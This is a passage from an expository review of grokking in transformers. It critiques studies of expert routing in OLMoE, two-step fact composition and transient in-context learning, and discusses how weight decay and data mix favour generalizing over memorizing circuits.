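Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every sample, Li and colleagues listed each layer's main experts in order of importance. They measured how much two samples' routes differ by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. For example, turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion.

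Early in pretraining, most samples took nearly the same route. The routes diverged as the model learned individual samples, then became more alike after the samples met the memorization criterion. The early layers changed most, while routes in the last layer grew further apart. Routes for mathematics and code did not steadily converge, so the sharing seems to develop mainly within a domain. A much smaller model with 55 million parameters showed the same pattern.

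The distance between routes correlates strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 depending on the domain. But Li and colleagues had only ten checkpoints and left out those before accuracy began its steady rise. Almost any two quantities that change steadily over the same few checkpoints will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that links simpler routing to better generalization, but the theorem assumes a fixed router, so it can't explain why the routes converge.

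The model is still changing internally as the routes converge, even though the loss on those samples is flat. The convergence does not identify a memorizing or generalizing circuit, since two texts can pass through the same experts for different reasons. Li and colleagues did not vary weight decay. They recorded parameter norms only to compare how quickly different parts of the model settled, and found that the routers settled fastest.

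### Could ordinary learning produce the same lag?

In the original experiments, the training and test examples came from the same table. In OLMoE, the comparison is between predicting web text and answering benchmark questions, which can require several skills at once. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 11% of the time, but if its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it solves the problem 60% of the time. Steady improvement in ordinary skills can therefore look like a late jump in benchmark scores.

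Part of the pattern also comes from how Li and colleagues form their groups. They choose training samples whose loss settles at one checkpoint and questions whose answers settle at another, so the loss curve must flatten and the accuracy curve must rise at about those times. They link the two checkpoints only by matching samples to questions with similar wording, which doesn't show that learning those samples helped the model answer those questions.

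In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and that the study has no held-out examples of the kind used to define grokking. They tried to supply such examples with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred, for example, "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They called a pair exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

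For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed ones. A sixth pattern showed no lag. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long as those for the five patterns.

This design is closer to the original experiments, but phrases that occur in web text tend to contain common words, and random splits do not control for that. A model that learns common words first would do better on the exposed pairs even if it had not memorized any phrase. Accuracy on the exposed pairs also climbs gradually, with no long period of perfect accuracy before the unexposed pairs improve.

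Muckatira and colleagues examined the differences between the model's internal states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These differences spread over more independent directions after the model had generalized, so this kind of generalization does not seem to involve compression into a few directions. The researchers did not vary weight decay, measure the parameter norm or identify two competing circuits.

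Generalization can also come before memorization. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* studies language models during fine-tuning on reasoning problems. A model's performance on test problems is closely tied to the accuracy it had on training problems before it began to copy the training solutions exactly.

### Two-step facts learned over many passes

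Grokking is much clearer in transformers that train for a long time on a fixed set of invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on random links between 2,000 symbols, so it could not rely on real-world knowledge. Each link was a single fact, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included some of the conclusions that follow from two facts, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network had to complete other such conclusions without writing out the middle step.

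The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on unseen conclusions never exceeded 9.2%, and this accuracy became almost perfect only after roughly 50 times as many steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight decays with a time constant of 100,000 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up, the run lasted about seven time constants, enough for decay to remove most of an unused circuit.

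Wang and colleagues traced the generalizing circuit by swapping internal states between similar questions and checking whether the answer changed. They also applied the output layer to intermediate states to see which symbol scored highest. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the middle person, Michelle in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact. The network already represented the middle person when grokking began, but this representation had little influence on the answer. Its influence grew as the network generalized.

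Before that, the network probably stored most conclusions directly. Wang and colleagues infer this from the weak second step, but they did not locate the memorizing circuit.

They explain the transition by counting the facts each circuit has to store. Let A be the number of single facts and φ the number of training conclusions per single fact. Then

memorizing circuit: A + φA = (1 + φ)A

generalizing circuit: at most 2A

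The generalizing circuit needs up to two copies of each fact because it looks up the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones. The memorizing circuit has to store at least 4.1 times as many facts as the generalizing one at φ = 7.2, and at least 9.5 times as many at φ = 18. Networks generalized sooner when the ratio φ was higher, and at φ = 18 accuracy on unseen conclusions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

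Wang and colleagues then increased the number of symbols while keeping φ at 9. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing stayed about the same, measured in passes over the data. They conclude that the mix of data matters rather than its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

But it is compatible with the efficiency argument. Unlike the rule for modular addition, the general circuit here also has to store the individual facts, so the storage that both circuits need grows together. By this count, memorization would be more efficient only below about one conclusion per fact. Taking a network that has already generalized and training it further on data below that ratio would be a counterpart to the ungrokking experiment.

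The stronger the weight decay, the sooner the networks grokked. This fits the efficiency account, although decay could also speed up learning in other ways. Wang and colleagues used the number of stored facts as a stand-in for complexity and did not compare the norms of the two circuits.

### Where the circuit fails

Wang and colleagues excluded 5% of the single facts from the conclusions used in training. The network learned these facts individually, but its accuracy on conclusions that combined them stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

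The circuit explains this failure. To use a fact as the second step, the network needs a copy of it in the upper layers, and nothing in training causes the network to store one there if the fact never appears in that role. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper halves of the network share their weights, it slowly learned to combine these facts too. The failure didn't occur on a second task, comparing two people's ages, because the network looks up both ages in parallel in the same layers.

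The transformer stores many facts twice. This takes less storage than memorizing every conclusion, but more than the most compact algorithm, which would store each fact once and use the same lookup twice.

Very long training does not guarantee generalization. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that was trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It got about 98% of familiar additions and subtractions right, but none of 40 held-out combinations.

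### Is a grokked model better?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used the same kind of two-step facts with a transformer that shares weights across its layers. They tested it on conclusions that required combining facts it had seen only individually in training. They then added training questions that combined one of these facts with an ordinary fact, but none that combined two of these facts.

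| Added training questions | Correct answers to test conclusions | Middle person found inside the network | Combining new facts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stable after about 1 million steps | yes | partly |
| Test facts in both positions | within 300,000 steps | yes | partly, to the same extent |
| Test facts in the second position only | late, with a curve that looks like grokking | no | fails |

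The first network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but took roughly ten times as long to generalize. The second reached the same kind of solution much sooner because its training data contained more useful combinations. He and colleagues conclude that the network establishes its reasoning route early and that grokking then gradually connects more facts to it. Their comparison shows that better data can substitute for much longer training, but not that the first network would have done just as well if stopped early.

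The third network suggests that accuracy curves alone are not enough to identify grokking. This matters for OLMoE, because no one has traced a circuit in it. He and colleagues call the third network's case "fake" grokking, but they searched for the middle person by applying the output layer to intermediate states, so they may have missed a representation in another form.

For the transfer test, the networks were fine-tuned on 2,000 new facts along with 8,000 old ones. When a new fact formed the first step, the networks with the expected circuit could often complete the second step immediately. When the new fact formed the second step, these networks found the correct middle person but could not retrieve the fact. To do so, they needed another long period of training, or many more examples that used the new facts in combination.

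Sharing weights between layers therefore did not give the network a procedure that works for any fact. He and colleagues identified the general route but not a competing memorizing circuit. They did not vary weight decay or measure the parameter norm.

### In-context learning that fades

A network can also move in the opposite direction, from a flexible strategy to stored answers. In-context learning means using examples in the input to work out an answer, without changing any weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this ability can appear during training and then fade.

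Singh and colleagues gave a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. The eight always included examples of the character in the ninth image, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the input or remember it. To find out which it did, they tested it on inputs that gave familiar characters new labels.

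Without regularization, the network first learned to use the examples in its context, then gradually relied more on stored labels, while its training loss kept falling. With a suitable L2 penalty, in-context learning lasted until training ended, and the ability to answer from memory faded instead. Penalties above 0.0001 were too strong and made in-context learning temporary again. Singh and colleagues trained with Adam and added the penalty to the loss, so its strength is not directly comparable with λ in AdamW.

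They concluded from the effect of the penalty that in-context learning has a lower norm than stored labels, but they did not measure the two norms or isolate two complete circuits. In-context learning remained temporary when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but lasted longer when they applied it to the image encoder or the main processing blocks. Other researchers had already found stored associations in the processing blocks, so decay may help by weakening them.

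The experiment resembles single-pass training because there are so many possible sequences that the network almost never sees the same one twice. But it uses only 32,000 images, so in a full run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences each, each image appears as the final question about 50,000 times on average. Facts can therefore repeat even when whole sequences don't, and each repetition gives training a chance to rebuild a stored answer. Ordinary text also repeats common facts in different passages, so single-pass training may allow more competition between strategies than it would if nothing repeated.

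### Does efficiency explain the fading?

Varma and colleagues propose that in-context learning is a generalizing algorithm, which weight decay should favour when the dataset is large enough. A network has to store more labels as the number of kinds of character grows, while the rule for copying a label from the input stays the same. Consistent with this, in-context learning faded more slowly in Singh and colleagues' runs with more kinds of character. But each kind also appeared less often in those runs, which alone could have slowed the learning of stored labels.

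The runs without regularization are harder to explain. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent favours efficient circuits even without weight decay. If so, and if in-context learning is the more efficient strategy, it should not have faded. Perhaps the two strategies do not produce equally good logits. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention can match the new image to the examples only imperfectly, so stored labels eventually give a lower loss. Weight decay would then shrink the weights but slightly raise the training loss, as it does when it makes a network forget randomly labelled examples in modular addition.

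Later work supports the idea of an imperfect match. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* changed the training inputs to include the exact image the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in a two-layer transformer and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer set-up. Only the data changed, so weight decay is not the only way to preserve the ability.

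In the hybrid strategy that eventually dominates, the network stores which label belongs to a character but can use that label only if it appears in the input. To locate the switch between strategies, the researchers replaced the second layer in checkpoints from throughout training with its final version. This hardly changed the network's behaviour after the earliest stage. Both strategies therefore used much the same second layer, and the switch came from a change in the first layer's role.

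That shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had already switched to the later strategy.

These experiments identify the competing strategies in more detail than the earlier work, but they did not test weight decay or compare norms. Because the strategies share so many weights, it isn't clear how to measure a separate norm for each.
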